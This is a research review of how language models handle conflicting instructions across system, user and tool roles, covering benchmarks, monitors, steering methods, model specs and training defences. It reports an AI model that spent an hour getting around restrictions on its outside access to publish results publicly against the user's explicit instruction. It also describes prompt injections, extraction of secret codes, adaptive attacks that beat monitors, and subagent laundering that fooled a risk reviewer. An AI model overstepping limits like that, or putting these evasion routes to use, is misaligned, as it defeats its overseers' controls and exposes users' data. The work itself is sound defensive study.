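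A model that ignored the roles would follow the system message at most half the time, since each constraint was in the system message in half of the prompts. GPT-4o's 47% on the basic version is therefore consistent with ignoring the roles. Llama-3.1-8B's 7% is so low that the model probably favoured the user's constraint, perhaps because it came last and next to the task. The models were also biased towards certain constraints. For example, all six favoured lowercase over capitals and more than ten sentences over fewer than five.

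Geng and colleagues then stated the priority in plain text, with a sentence such as "Follow Constraint 1 over Constraint 2 when they conflict". In some versions they also numbered the constraints. The table shows how often each model obeyed the higher-priority constraint when this sentence was in the user message.

| Model | Role tags only | Priority stated | Priority stated and constraints numbered |
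|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 19% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 22% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14% | 37% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 45% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 40% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 47% | 75% |

Numbering the constraints and stating which one took priority had far more effect than the role tags. For the larger models, it hardly mattered where the statement appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 77% with it in the system message and almost the same with it in the user message. This is bad for security because anyone who can write a user message could presumably add an equally effective statement favouring their own instruction.

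The results show that these models could usually resolve a conflict when the text included instructions for doing so. They don't show whether the models had misread the role tags or disregarded them, because the numbered version added both an easy way to identify each constraint and a rule for ranking them. The middle column doesn't separate these two effects either, because without the numbers a model had to guess which constraint was "Constraint 1".

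The models' comments on the conflicts are more informative. Llama-3.1-70B mentioned the contradiction in 20% of its replies, more than any other model. It obeyed the system message in 31% of those replies, the user in 38% and neither in the rest. So it could detect a conflict and still follow the lower-ranked instruction. GPT-4o mentioned the contradiction in 12% of its replies and almost never followed the user's constraint in them (0.7%), although about half satisfied neither constraint. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy, which seems likely. But a model's output can point out that two instructions disagree without the model having identified which role each came from.

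### Three stages at which a model can fail

The written reasoning of newer models gives researchers more to examine than the final reply. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide obedience to the hierarchy into three stages and assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong:

- Identification: the reasoning should mention the instructions that apply.
- Resolution: it should work out which of them prevails.
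- Realisation: the reply should carry out that decision.

The researchers took conflicts between system and user messages from an existing benchmark and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two conflicting messages. Some conflicts were about formatting. In others, which they call safety conflicts, the user tried to extract a secret or gain access that the system message had forbidden. When a reply broke the system message's rule, another model read the reasoning and judged where the process had failed.

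Longer conversations generally led to more failures, but the type of failure depended on the model and the task. In the formatting conflicts, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed at resolution when the instructions were adjacent. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed at identification, not mentioning the system's instruction. Gemma-4-31B also shifted towards identification failures, but it failed much less often overall.

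The safety conflicts gave different results. Qwen usually mentioned the relevant instructions and then ranked them wrongly. Gemma rarely failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed modestly more often as conversations grew longer, and its failures were mostly at realisation. In one such failure, the system message contained a secret access code that the reply must not include, and the user asked the model for its instructions as pseudocode (a rough outline of a program). Its reasoning included the requirement to keep the access code out of the reply, but the reply translated the instructions faithfully and included the access code.

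These stages don't correspond exactly to misreading and disregarding. "Identification" means finding the instructions, not recognising who wrote them. Resolution failures include both cases where the reasoning attributes an instruction to the wrong source and cases where the source is right but the ranking is wrong, so Qwen's could be of either kind. Kariyappa and Suh also treat overlooked conflicts inconsistently, because their definition puts these under resolution but their scoring rule puts them under identification. The realisation failures are the clearest cases of a model breaking a rule that it had correctly worked out, though they look more like carelessness than a decision to disobey. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what a model computes, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge.

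### Detecting a conflict without acting on it

A simpler experiment by Kariyappa and Suh gives stronger evidence that a model can have the necessary information and not use it. Gemma-4-31B's system message included an instruction to respond only in English, along with about a dozen other general instructions. After some harmless exchanges, the user asked the model to rewrite its previous answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one harmless exchange and 0% of the time after eight.

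The researchers also gave the model the same conversations but changed the final task to judging whether the latest user message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction. It answered almost perfectly at every conversation length. It was nearly as good at judging whether a reply it had already written broke the rules.

In a larger test on formatting, Gemma caught 99.6% of the conflicts and gave an unnecessary warning on only 0.2% of compatible requests, so Gemma, at least, can tell the two apart. A test made up only of conflicts couldn't establish this, because a detector that always answered yes would also do well on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 98.2% of the formatting conflicts but gave unnecessary warnings on 12.2% of compatible requests.

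The experiment shows that Gemma could recover the ranking when asked, so the natural interpretation is that it disregarded the system message rather than misread it. But the question may have helped by mentioning higher-priority instructions and prompting the model to look for them, which an ordinary request does not do. Gemma may not have considered the ranking at all while writing in French.

Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors, each of which runs the same model a second time. The input monitor checks the conversation for conflicts while the model writes its main reply. If it finds one, the software discards the reply, adds a specific warning and starts again. The output monitor checks the finished draft and has the model revise it if necessary. On the formatting conflicts, the output monitor reduced failures by 81% to 99% across three models. It also increased the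 typical response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

The monitors did less well against adaptive attacks, in which another model had up to eight attempts at each target and revised its attack in response to the results. The input monitor reduced successful attacks by 56% on Gemma, 45% on GPT-5.3, and less on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better detection would have made little difference, because the monitor had flagged almost all of the attacks that still succeeded. In those cases, one run of the model detected the conflict, and another run broke the rule despite being warned.

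### Signals inside the model

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) looked for the same pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B, using 120,000 prompts based on the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. Some prompts put the two constraints in different roles. Others put both in the user message and attached a social cue to each, for example attributing one to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or one to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority.

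Zeng estimated how much each constraint directly raised or lowered the model's score for the first token of its reply. To do this, Zeng added up what the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, passed on from the words of that constraint. If one constraint raised the score and the other lowered it, Zeng counted the conflict as detected.

| Type of conflict | Conflict detected | Higher-ranked constraint prevailed, where detected |
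|---|---|---|
| System against user | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| Majority against minority | 16.4% | 71.7% |

Zeng concludes that the model detects conflicts between roles more often than conflicts between social groups, but rarely resolves them in favour of the system message. If so, the model disregards the role labels rather than misreading them. But "detects" is too strong. Two constraints can pull the first token in opposite directions simply because they call for different words, even if the model represents neither the conflict nor the roles. The first token is also a poor indicator of whether a reply will be long or short. The second column is better evidence because it matches how rarely this model obeyed the system message in practice.

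The effect of social cues was also smaller than it appears in the table. In the simpler prompts from *Control Illusion*, Llama-3.1-8B followed the chief executive's constraint 42% of the time, compared with 7% for the system message. But a model that ignored rank could also score 42%, assuming that each constraint was the chief executive's equally often. The figures for social cues passed 50% only in the longer, more detailed prompts, reaching 60% for the majority's constraint.

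### Changing the balance directly

If the privileged text merely has too little influence, increasing its influence should restore the hierarchy. Zeng first tried steering. The steering direction was the average difference between activations on the majority-against-minority prompts and activations on the system-against-user prompts.

Stronger steering did not make the model favour the system message over the user's. It shortened the answer when the system asked for fewer than 5 words and the user for at least 30, and also when the roles were reversed. In a test about how often to use the word "like", steering raised the count whether the system or the user had asked for more, to 339 uses in one case where the system had allowed fewer than two. Zeng describes this as strengthening instruction-following without regard to role. Since the text also became repetitive and sometimes incoherent,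 some of the effect may have been damage to the model.

A later method, V-Steer, works much better. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, change how much particular tokens contribute to the output of an attention head. That output is a weighted sum:

output = Σ_t a_t · v_t

Here v_t is a list of numbers that carries information from token t, and a_t is the attention the head gives to that token. V-Steer multiplies v_t by a number above 1 for the privileged instruction and below 1 for the conflicting one, but only in heads where the conflicting instruction had more influence on the first token of the reply.

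| Model | Obeyed the system message | With V-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, task repeated in the system message | 4.9% | 92.0% |

All three models could evidently satisfy the system's constraint in most cases once its text had enough influence. This doesn't explain why the text lacked that influence before, because with V-Steer the model doesn't have to recognise the roles or rank them. The software identifies for V-Steer which words are privileged and which ones conflict with them.

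V-Steer can strengthen or weaken text regardless of its authority. When Zeng and colleagues used it to weaken the chief executive's constraint and strengthen the intern's, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the chief executive fell from 42% to 15%. Applying V-Steer to prompt injection would probably be harder than applying it to formatting conflicts, because the software can identify which tokens came from a web page but not which of them contain a hostile instruction. Weakening the whole page could make the model worse at summarising it.

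### Current rates, and warnings that help

Models have improved since 2024, though by less than a comparison of headline figures suggests. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, some between system and user messages and others between the user's task and an instruction in tool output. Overall compliance with the hierarchy ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Average compliance was 84.6% in system-user conflicts and 69.6% in user-tool conflicts.

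| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-4o scored 85.7% here for following the system message over the user's, compared with an average of 41% in the 2024 conflicts. The tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but most of the gap must come from the choice of test, since many of the new conflicts are easier to resolve than a dispute over word counts. But the best current models are clearly ahead of GPT-4o on tool output. In a sample of 10,000 replies that resisted an injection, about 96% also completed the user's task fully or substantially, so refusing to do anything at all doesn't explain most of the success there.

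Models resisted some kinds of instruction much more often than others, which wouldn't happen if they simply ignored instructions from tools. On average, they resisted 80% of injections meant to make them disclose information but only 50% of those meant to change the format of the reply, for example by adding an emoji. For GLM 5, the figures were 91% and 38%. These models seem to have judged instructions partly by their content. They may have recognised harmful requests as attacks, or realised that the instruction came from a tool and decided that an emoji would do no harm. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every kind. But the injections were a fixed set, and GPT-5.4, which also did very well on them, almost always fell for the imitations that Edelman and colleagues used.

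McCauley and colleagues also varied the system message's warning about tool output. With no warning, average compliance was 63.4%. A brief instruction to treat tool output as untrusted raised it to 69.3%, and a detailed warning about prompt injection raised it to 76.2%.

Warnings helped some models much more than others. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both complied about 31% of the time. With the detailed warning, Grok complied 88.9% of the time and Nova only 35.2%. A warning adds no new marker to the web page, so Grok must already have been able to tell which text to distrust, by its tag or by some other cue. Its original failures therefore look mostly like disregard. Nova may have been unable to identify the tool's text, or it may have given the warning as little weight as the rest of the system message.

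Grok may also have improved partly because it recognized the attacks, since the detailed warning described prompt injection. One result suggests this. Grok resisted injections better when they openly asked it to abandon its task (77%) than when they were plain instructions (51%), although for most models the open request was harder to resist.

### A warning that barely helped

Ye and colleagues tested a warning against their own attack, which imitates the style of a model's reasoning inside a user message. The warning, a line in the system prompt, told the model to look out for fabricated or manipulative user messages, and for imitated reasoning in particular. The attack worked on gpt-oss-20b 96% of the time with or without the warning. With the warning, the success rate fell only from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% on OpenAI's o4-mini.

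The models often mentioned the warning in their genuine reasoning but still failed to recognise the imitation. Ye and colleagues infer that the models were trying to respect the hierarchy but didn't see that it applied to this text.

The small effect of the warning is not enough to support that inference, though it is plausible. In the adaptive attacks that Kariyappa and Suh ran, a general reminder of the hierarchy barely changed the results for GPT-5.3 and worsened them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The input monitor still flagged nearly all the attacks that succeeded despite the reminder, so a warning can fail even when the model can detect the problem. Ye and colleagues also tested only one warning, on three OpenAI models that are no longer current.

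Their case rests more on the fact that the models mentioned the warning in their reasoning without identifying the fake, and on the earlier finding that rewording the imitation made the attack much less effective. If the models had recognised the text as the user's but given the user too much authority, its resemblance to their own reasoning should have mattered much less.

### Which failures each account explains

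Misreading best explains attacks that disguise their source, such as the injections that a model misattributed when Edelman and colleagues questioned it. Stating the hierarchy more strongly would not have fixed this, because the model would have applied it to the wrong source.

Disregard is the better explanation when nothing is disguised, as when a user openly asks the model to rewrite an answer in French. A model could still lose track of the system message's special status, particularly in a long conversation, but Gemma could report the conflict when asked. The formatting conflicts from 2024 are probably also cases of disregard, since the numbered constraints and V-Steer both improved results greatly without making the role tags any clearer.

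It remains unclear whether models that follow plain injections in tool output misread the label or disregard it. Grok's response to warnings suggests that it disregards the label, while Nova's lack of response is consistent with either explanation. Asking a model where a passage came from and comparing its answer with what it does next would help distinguish the two, provided the question doesn't make the model more careful.

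Neither misreading nor disregarding the label explains the leaked access code, where the model's reasoning reached the right decision but its reply did not carry it out. Such cases may make up a larger share of failures as models improve at the earlier stages. When Kariyappa and Suh added their monitors to the formatting tests, the remaining failures shifted from identification and resolution towards realisation, the stage at which the reply carries out the decision.

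## Where text comes from versus whether to act on it

A model can identify the source of every passage correctly, give each source the weight its developer intended, and still be unable to determine what to do with a request in an email. Tool text has no authority of its own, but people often ask for tasks that a model can do only by acting on the contents of that text.

### One email, two requests

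Kariyappa and Suh describe an assistant at a company called ACME. The assistant's system message forbids it from sharing project details with outsiders. The assistant opens the user's inbox with a tool and finds an email from an outside address, whose sender asks when the next model will be released.

If the user asked for a summary of new emails, the assistant should report the question without answering it. If the user asked it to respond to new emails, the assistant has to respond to the question. The email and its tool tag are the same in both cases. The system message still applies in the second case, so a good reply would not give the date.

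Kariyappa and Suh conclude that no message is inherently an instruction or data. They write ψ_I(m, C) for the behaviour message m calls for in context C, and ψ_D(m, C) for the content the model should process without acting on it. For this email, ψ_I is empty when the user wants a summary, but contains a directive to answer the sender when the user wants replies. That directive has only the privilege of a tool message, so the rule in the system message overrides it.

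When a user tells a model to respond to an email, "respond" can fairly be described as the only instruction, and the email as the material the model applies it to. But this doesn't give the protection of a parameterised query, where a restaurant name can only change which rows match. The contents of the email determine whether responding means answering a question, accepting an invitation or sending a file.

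### Installing a stranger's software

Setup instructions are a harder case. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to download and install a project. The project's README file lists the steps: install some libraries, run a script, copy a settings file. The user wants the agent to follow these steps, because that is what installing the project involves.

Suppose the file also lists a step that opens the computer to outside connections. This is a normal part of setup for some server software, but it would be alarming for a photo editor. Every step comes from the same file, under the same tag and in the same imperative style, so an agent that reads the tag perfectly still can't tell from it which steps to carry out. The agent also needs to know what the software is for, what the user expects, and how much damage a mistake could do.

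### A measure of separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, tried to define exactly what it would mean for a model to keep the two apart. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction argument and a data argument, whose output is a probability distribution over replies. They take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short extra request, and compare the replies with the probe in each place:

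sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how different two distributions are, the plus sign joins texts, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of tasks, data and probes. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would reply the same way in both cases and score 0, while a model that carried out requests only when they appeared in the instruction argument would score high.

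Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, because there are too many possible replies. Zverev and colleagues therefore look for a telltale word, which they call a witness. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If the reply contains "murder", the model has almost certainly answered the probe.

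The separation score covers only the probes that a model answers, as shown by the witness appearing, when they are in the instructions. It is the share of those probes that the model does not answer when they are in the data. The utility score is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instructions and 60 of those 80 in the data, its separation is 25% and its utility is 80%.

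The researchers built a dataset of 9,160 such cases, called SEP, and put the instructions in the system message and the data in the user message. They also tried to improve separation by choosing the best of several prompt templates for each model and by fine-tuning. Each cell in the table gives separation first and utility second.

| Model | Plain prompts | Best template | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
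| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% / 79.2% | 89.5% / 83.2% | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |

Fine-tuning raised separation a lot but usually lowered utility substantially. Averaged over the seven open models in the study, separation rose from 37.5% to 95.5% while utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. The two scores should be read together. For example, with its best template, Gemma-2B separated 92.4% of the probes that counted but answered only 15.3% of the probes it was supposed to answer.

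The scores for plain prompts overstate the problem, because someone who asks about crows in a user message is entitled to an answer, and nothing in the system message forbade one. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge this, which is one reason they then tested templates. GPT-4's template marked the task and the data with separate tags and prohibited the model from treating the data as instructions. Its separation score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, so it could evidently tell the two apart when the prompt called for it. GPT-4 had also helped to write the dataset, which may have given it an advantage. Even with the template, the figures imply that it answered about 400 probes that it should only have processed.

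All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The definition has remained more useful. The usual score still comes from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, and *ASIDE* (2025), for example, uses that score to test a change to model architecture.

### Where the definition stops working

The definition works well for the kind of failure Zverev and colleagues had in mind. In their email example, Phi-3-medium had instructions to summarise some emails and never to carry out requests found in them. In one email, a colleague named Daniel asked the user for a confirmation email, and the model sent one. Nobody had attacked the model, but it treated a harmless request to the user as a request to itself.

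But suppose we apply the same measure to the task "reply to my emails", where the data is a colleague's email and the probe is a question in it about when a meeting starts. A good assistant looks up the time and puts it in the reply. It would also give the time if the question were in the instructions. The witness, the starting time, therefore appears in both cases, and the score counts this as a failure. An assistant that ignored the question would get a perfect score.

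The score is reliable only when the task gives the model no reason to act on the probe. SEP meets this condition because its probes have nothing to do with the tasks, and *ASIDE* describes the probe as an "unrelated instruction". The formula is still valid because it averages over a chosen distribution of tasks, but more separation is not always better.

A defender of the concept could say that a model replying to emails still treats them as data, since it acts only on the user's instruction. That preserves the concept, but the measure uses only outputs, so it cannot show whether the model is following the user or the emails. The word "data" would also be much less reassuring, because a README would count as data even while the agent runs every command in it.

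Kariyappa and Suh avoid the problem by letting ψ_I depend on the whole context. Their definition gives the right answer for both versions of the email request, but it includes no procedure for calculating ψ_I, and that calculation requires all the difficult judgement. By contrast, anyone can compute the score that Zverev and colleagues propose.

### One tag, several meanings

A tool tag marks how a piece of text reached the model. Developers also want the model to infer from the tag how far to rely on the text and whether to obey it, but the answers can differ between texts that arrived the same way. All the texts in this table would have the same tag.

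| Tool text | Should the model rely on its claims? | Should the model act on its instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| A calculator's result | Yes | It contains none |
| A stranger's web page | Only with some support | No |
| The README of a project the user asked to install | Mostly | Yes, where installation needs them |
| An email the user asked the model to answer | Not automatically | Only as far as a proper reply requires |

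The source with more authority can even be the less reliable one. If a user insists that 17 × 24 is 398 and the calculator returns 408, the model should accept the calculator's figure. If the user then asks for the answer in French, the model should write in French. The user has more authority than the calculator but is less reliable about multiplication, so no single ranking of roles can represent both authority and reliability.

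Reynolds (2026) draws a related distinction in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* between authorisation (which source is entitled to direct an action) and causal sensitivity (which changes in the context alter the response). The calculator's result should alter the response, even though it is not authorised to direct any action. Evidence that tool text influences a model is therefore not enough to show a fault.

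Using one marker to show both where text comes from and whether to act on it could also cause trouble in training. A model that learns to discount tool text in general may make poor use of its calculator, while one that learns from thousands of ordinary tasks to build on whatever its tools return may trust a web page in the same way. This is a guess about how the two lessons interact.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

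Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

In one of the Spec's examples, a developer quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to use them for style but not for substance. The quoted text asks the model to thank the customer at the end of every reply and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should add the thanks but refuse the discount. Both requests have the same label, so the model has to use the developer's instruction outside the quotation marks to tell which one to follow.

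Users can also pass authority down implicitly, as they do to a project's instruction files. OpenAI limits this to cases where it fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects, and the Spec asks the model to use common sense:

- Ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task.
- Follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk.
- Ask first if an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects.
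- Otherwise make a best guess, and tell the user plainly about the assumption.

The model should also consider where the tool found the text. An instruction file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

A correct user tag doesn't always mean the model should act on the text either. In another example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for help with an email about it. The last line of the article, which the user may not have read, is a request to search the user's mail for Social Security numbers and forward the results to a stranger. The line is in a user message, but OpenAI wants the model to treat it as if it were in quotation marks and ask whether the user meant it.

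Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) ranks people and organisations instead of message types. Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. They usually have priority in that order, but this "is not a strict hierarchy", because operators cannot override certain entitlements of users. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat instructions inside them as information.

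Anthropic says that Claude should not directly follow instructions contained in an email, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to carry out its principals' wishes. Anthropic also separates reliability from authority more explicitly here than OpenAI does. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and be sceptical of a low-quality website, but neither the tool nor the website becomes a principal.

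OpenAI and Anthropic would probably want the same behaviour in the email and README examples, but they describe it differently. OpenAI lets some authority pass to the file, while Anthropic leaves all of it with the user and treats the file as evidence of what the user wants done. Anthropic's description seems slightly safer because under it no step in the README has authority of its own.

### Fixed rules or judgement in context

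The best argument for fixed rules is that the tag is the only thing about a web page that its author cannot write, provided the software sanitises the page properly. The author at least partly controls almost everything else a model could judge by, such as how relevant, urgent or routine an instruction seems. A model that considers whether an instruction is reasonable has to consider the attacker's case for it. OpenAI recognises this danger in the Spec and tells the model not to let lower-ranked text influence how it interprets higher-ranked principles, whether through commands, moral appeals or logical argument.

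Fixed rules are also easier to check. A program can often determine whether a reply obeyed the higher-ranked message, but deciding whether a model showed good judgement requires another judge. Reynolds had a language model grade 54 replies to prompts that required distinguishing, for example, a quotation from a command, and gave it the expected behaviour for each prompt. In a follow-up with three grading models, each with two levels of information, none recognised more than two of the eleven replies that Reynolds had labelled partial successes. The test used only 18 prompts and one person's provisional labels, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers who want to train judgement may have trouble measuring it.

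The argument for judgement is that any simple rule about tool text gives bad answers. A model that may never act on such text cannot install software or answer mail. Letting the model act on it whenever the user says so fails in another case from the Spec, where a user tells the model to follow new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has added steps to the page that switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. Because the user has delegated authority to this page, the model can tell that something is wrong only from the content of the steps. OpenAI wants it to stop and ask.

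That example is rather easy, since hardly any IT department would want those changes. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, supports ignoring untrusted data by default but says the examples often have obvious answers and so don't show where the line is. A harder example might be a wiki page telling staff to log in at a new address, a request that both real IT departments and attackers make.

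A reasonable compromise is to limit what text can authorise according to its source, and to let the model use its judgement within that limit. Text from tools could then affect how the model does a task, but could never expand what the model is allowed to do. An assistant answering mail could tell a colleague when a meeting starts, but no email could give it permission to send files if the user had not. The model would still make mistakes, but they would do less harm. This compromise works much less well for installing software, because a user who asks for that has already given permission to run a stranger's code.

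### When software applies the wrong label

All of this assumes that the label is correct. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) examines cases where the label is wrong because of the harness, the program that runs a coding agent by assembling each input and carrying out the model's actions. A harness often lets a main agent hand part of a job to a subagent, a fresh run of a model with its own input. The subagent receives the assignment as a user message, although the main agent wrote it and may have taken its contents from a file or web page.

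In one test, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex harness on a project an attacker controlled. The project's files contained a request to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The main agent inspected the server's code and refused when it found the request in a file, but when it passed the request to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

Codex can also have a separate model review risky actions before it allows them. This reviewer rated the action as high risk but approved it, reasoning that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved it, but the reviewer had taken the subagent's user message as proof of consent.

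He and colleagues tried 13 attack goals, including data theft and running an attacker's code, on six harnesses. They achieved every goal on every harness when the agents' actions were unrestricted. They also achieved all 13 on each of the three harnesses that offered automatic review. Once outside text reached a user message, the attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. Scheduled tasks and long-running goals had the same weakness, because harnesses reintroduced stored text as user messages.

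These results don't completely isolate the effect of the tag, because the main agent had already made a mistake by obeying the file's request to delegate. In the server example, the subagent also seems to have gone ahead without inspecting the code, so it may have lacked information that the main agent had. But the reviewer recognised the danger and gave the false label as its reason for approving. He and colleagues point out that both models were correctly obeying the hierarchy they could see.

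A rule for subagents in Anthropic's constitution shows how easy this error is to make. When one instance of Claude directs others, it counts as their operator or user, and whatever they send back counts only as conversational input. This is sensible as long as the directing instance writes its own instructions. If it copies a paragraph from a web page into an assignment, the paragraph gains the authority of an operator or user.

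Harnesses could record where each piece of text came from, but a main agent usually blends its sources. An assignment might combine the user's request with details from a README. If the software gave the whole assignment the lowest privilege level among its sources, the subagent would have no instructions to follow. If it used the highest, text from the README would again have the user's authority. Keeping the user's exact words separate from everything the main agent added would help, although the subagent would still have to decide whether to act on the README.

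### The project's instructions against the user's

A model can also make the wrong decision when the labels are correct and nobody is attacking it. In a 2026 report on models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes one that had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model was working on NanoGPT, a public software project with instructions for contributors to submit results as a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can see on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its outside access, then followed the project's instructions and opened a pull request.

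The project's request was legitimate, relevant to the task and typical of what coding agents should usually follow. Without any other instruction, it would probably have passed most of the common-sense tests in the Spec. But the word "only" in the user's instruction ruled it out, so the model didn't need subtle judgement about what the user might have wanted. A fixed rule that explicit user instructions override a project's files would have given the right answer.

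OpenAI adds that earlier models were less persistent and gave up on the pull request when they could not find a way past the restrictions. These models had apparently tried to follow the project's instructions too, and the block on outside access kept their results private.

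## Training models to obey labels

Even a simple rule, such as one that puts a user's instructions above a project's files, has no effect until training gets the model to follow it. Since 2024, OpenAI and others have trained models on conflicts between messages of different rank. The large improvements that followed are the best evidence that training can get models to obey role tags.

### Examples of the right response

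Wallace and colleagues established this approach by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples they built. In some, the lower-ranked instructions agreed with the higher-ranked ones, and in others the two conflicted.

For examples in which the messages agree, the researchers had a model write a request with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They put these pieces in messages of different rank, then trained the model to give the response it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

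When instructions conflicted, the team trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. If the system message asks for a Spanish translation and the user's text is a command, the model should translate the command. To make examples for web browsing, the team trained a second model to insert instructions into search results, rewarding it when the first model obeyed them. The training target was the original answer to the user's question. The team treated every instruction on a web page as a conflict, which is simple but too strict for an agent that has to follow a README.

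Training on these examples improved robustness by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. It also worked much better than describing the hierarchy in a system message. The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests on two tests, one of which used requests that looked like jailbreaks.

Wallace and colleagues left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than browsing. Robustness to these also rose, by up to 34%, which they took as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy. The jailbreak result only weakly supports this because, according to the paper's appendix, the test put the jailbreaks in the system message, which was then the highest-ranked role. The hierarchy gives a model no reason to resist text there, so it seems more likely that the model learned to recognise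 attacks.

StruQ and SecAlign, the two defences that caused many false refusals in earlier tests, deal with the narrower problem of separating instructions from data. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes how both defences mark the boundary with special delimiters and filter those delimiters out of outside text.

StruQ trains the model on prompts that contain injections and raises the probability of the correct response. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this is not enough. If there were only two possible responses, making one more likely would make the other less likely. But a language model has a vast number of possible responses, so the correct one can become more likely while the response to the injection remains fairly likely. SecAlign therefore trains on both responses to widen the gap between their probabilities.

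An attack with wording optimised against the model succeeded against StruQ more than half the time. The strongest attack that Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues tried against SecAlign succeeded 8% of the time on Llama 3, and handwritten attacks never succeeded. This was encouraging because SecAlign's training had included only two simple kinds of attack.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

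OpenAI's IH-Challenge, released in March 2026, is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Guo and colleagues begin with an exact definition of the hierarchy. B_0 is the set of all possible responses, and C_i is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the role with rank i. Working down from the highest role:

- B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one response is in both sets
- B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

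A role's instructions therefore narrow the choice of responses only if they are compatible with what the higher roles have left. Here is an example with three messages:

| Role | Instruction | Responses still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| System | Include the word "kiwi" | Any response containing "kiwi" |
| Developer | Use only lowercase letters | Lowercase responses containing "kiwi" |
| User | Use only capital letters | No change, because no response can satisfy all three |

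Taken literally, the definition can discard instructions that the model could follow. Suppose the model must respond in lowercase and the user asks for a poem about fruit, written in capitals. No lowercase response satisfies the whole message, so the definition discards the request for a poem along with the request for capitals. Applying the definition to each instruction separately would fix this.

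Tool messages are a bigger problem for the formula. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to email a stranger. One response can do both, so the formula treats the instruction as compatible with the user's request. It gives the right answer only if we assume that the user implicitly ruled out actions they didn't ask for. OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't need this assumption, because it gives the page no authority.

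Guo and colleagues made the training tasks easy so that a failure would usually mean the model had handled the conflict badly, not that the task was too hard. A system message might require a certain word, ask for output in a standard data format, or forbid the model to reveal a PIN. Some tasks combine two to six such rules, and others ask the model to find an item in a message and report it in a strict format. A short program grades every response.

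The lower-ranked message comes from an attacker, another model with no safety guardrails. The attacker reads the higher-ranked instructions, writes a message, tests it on the current version of the model in training, and receives the grader's pass-or-fail result. It can then revise the message until it runs out of attempts. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder during training because the model it attacks keeps improving.

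A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. The dataset therefore includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message says is not confidential, and counts a refusal as a failure. A model trained without these requests looked slightly better on average robustness alone (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but it scored much worse on harmless requests (83.1% instead of 95.0%).

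The table shows the effect of the full training on GPT-5-Mini.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
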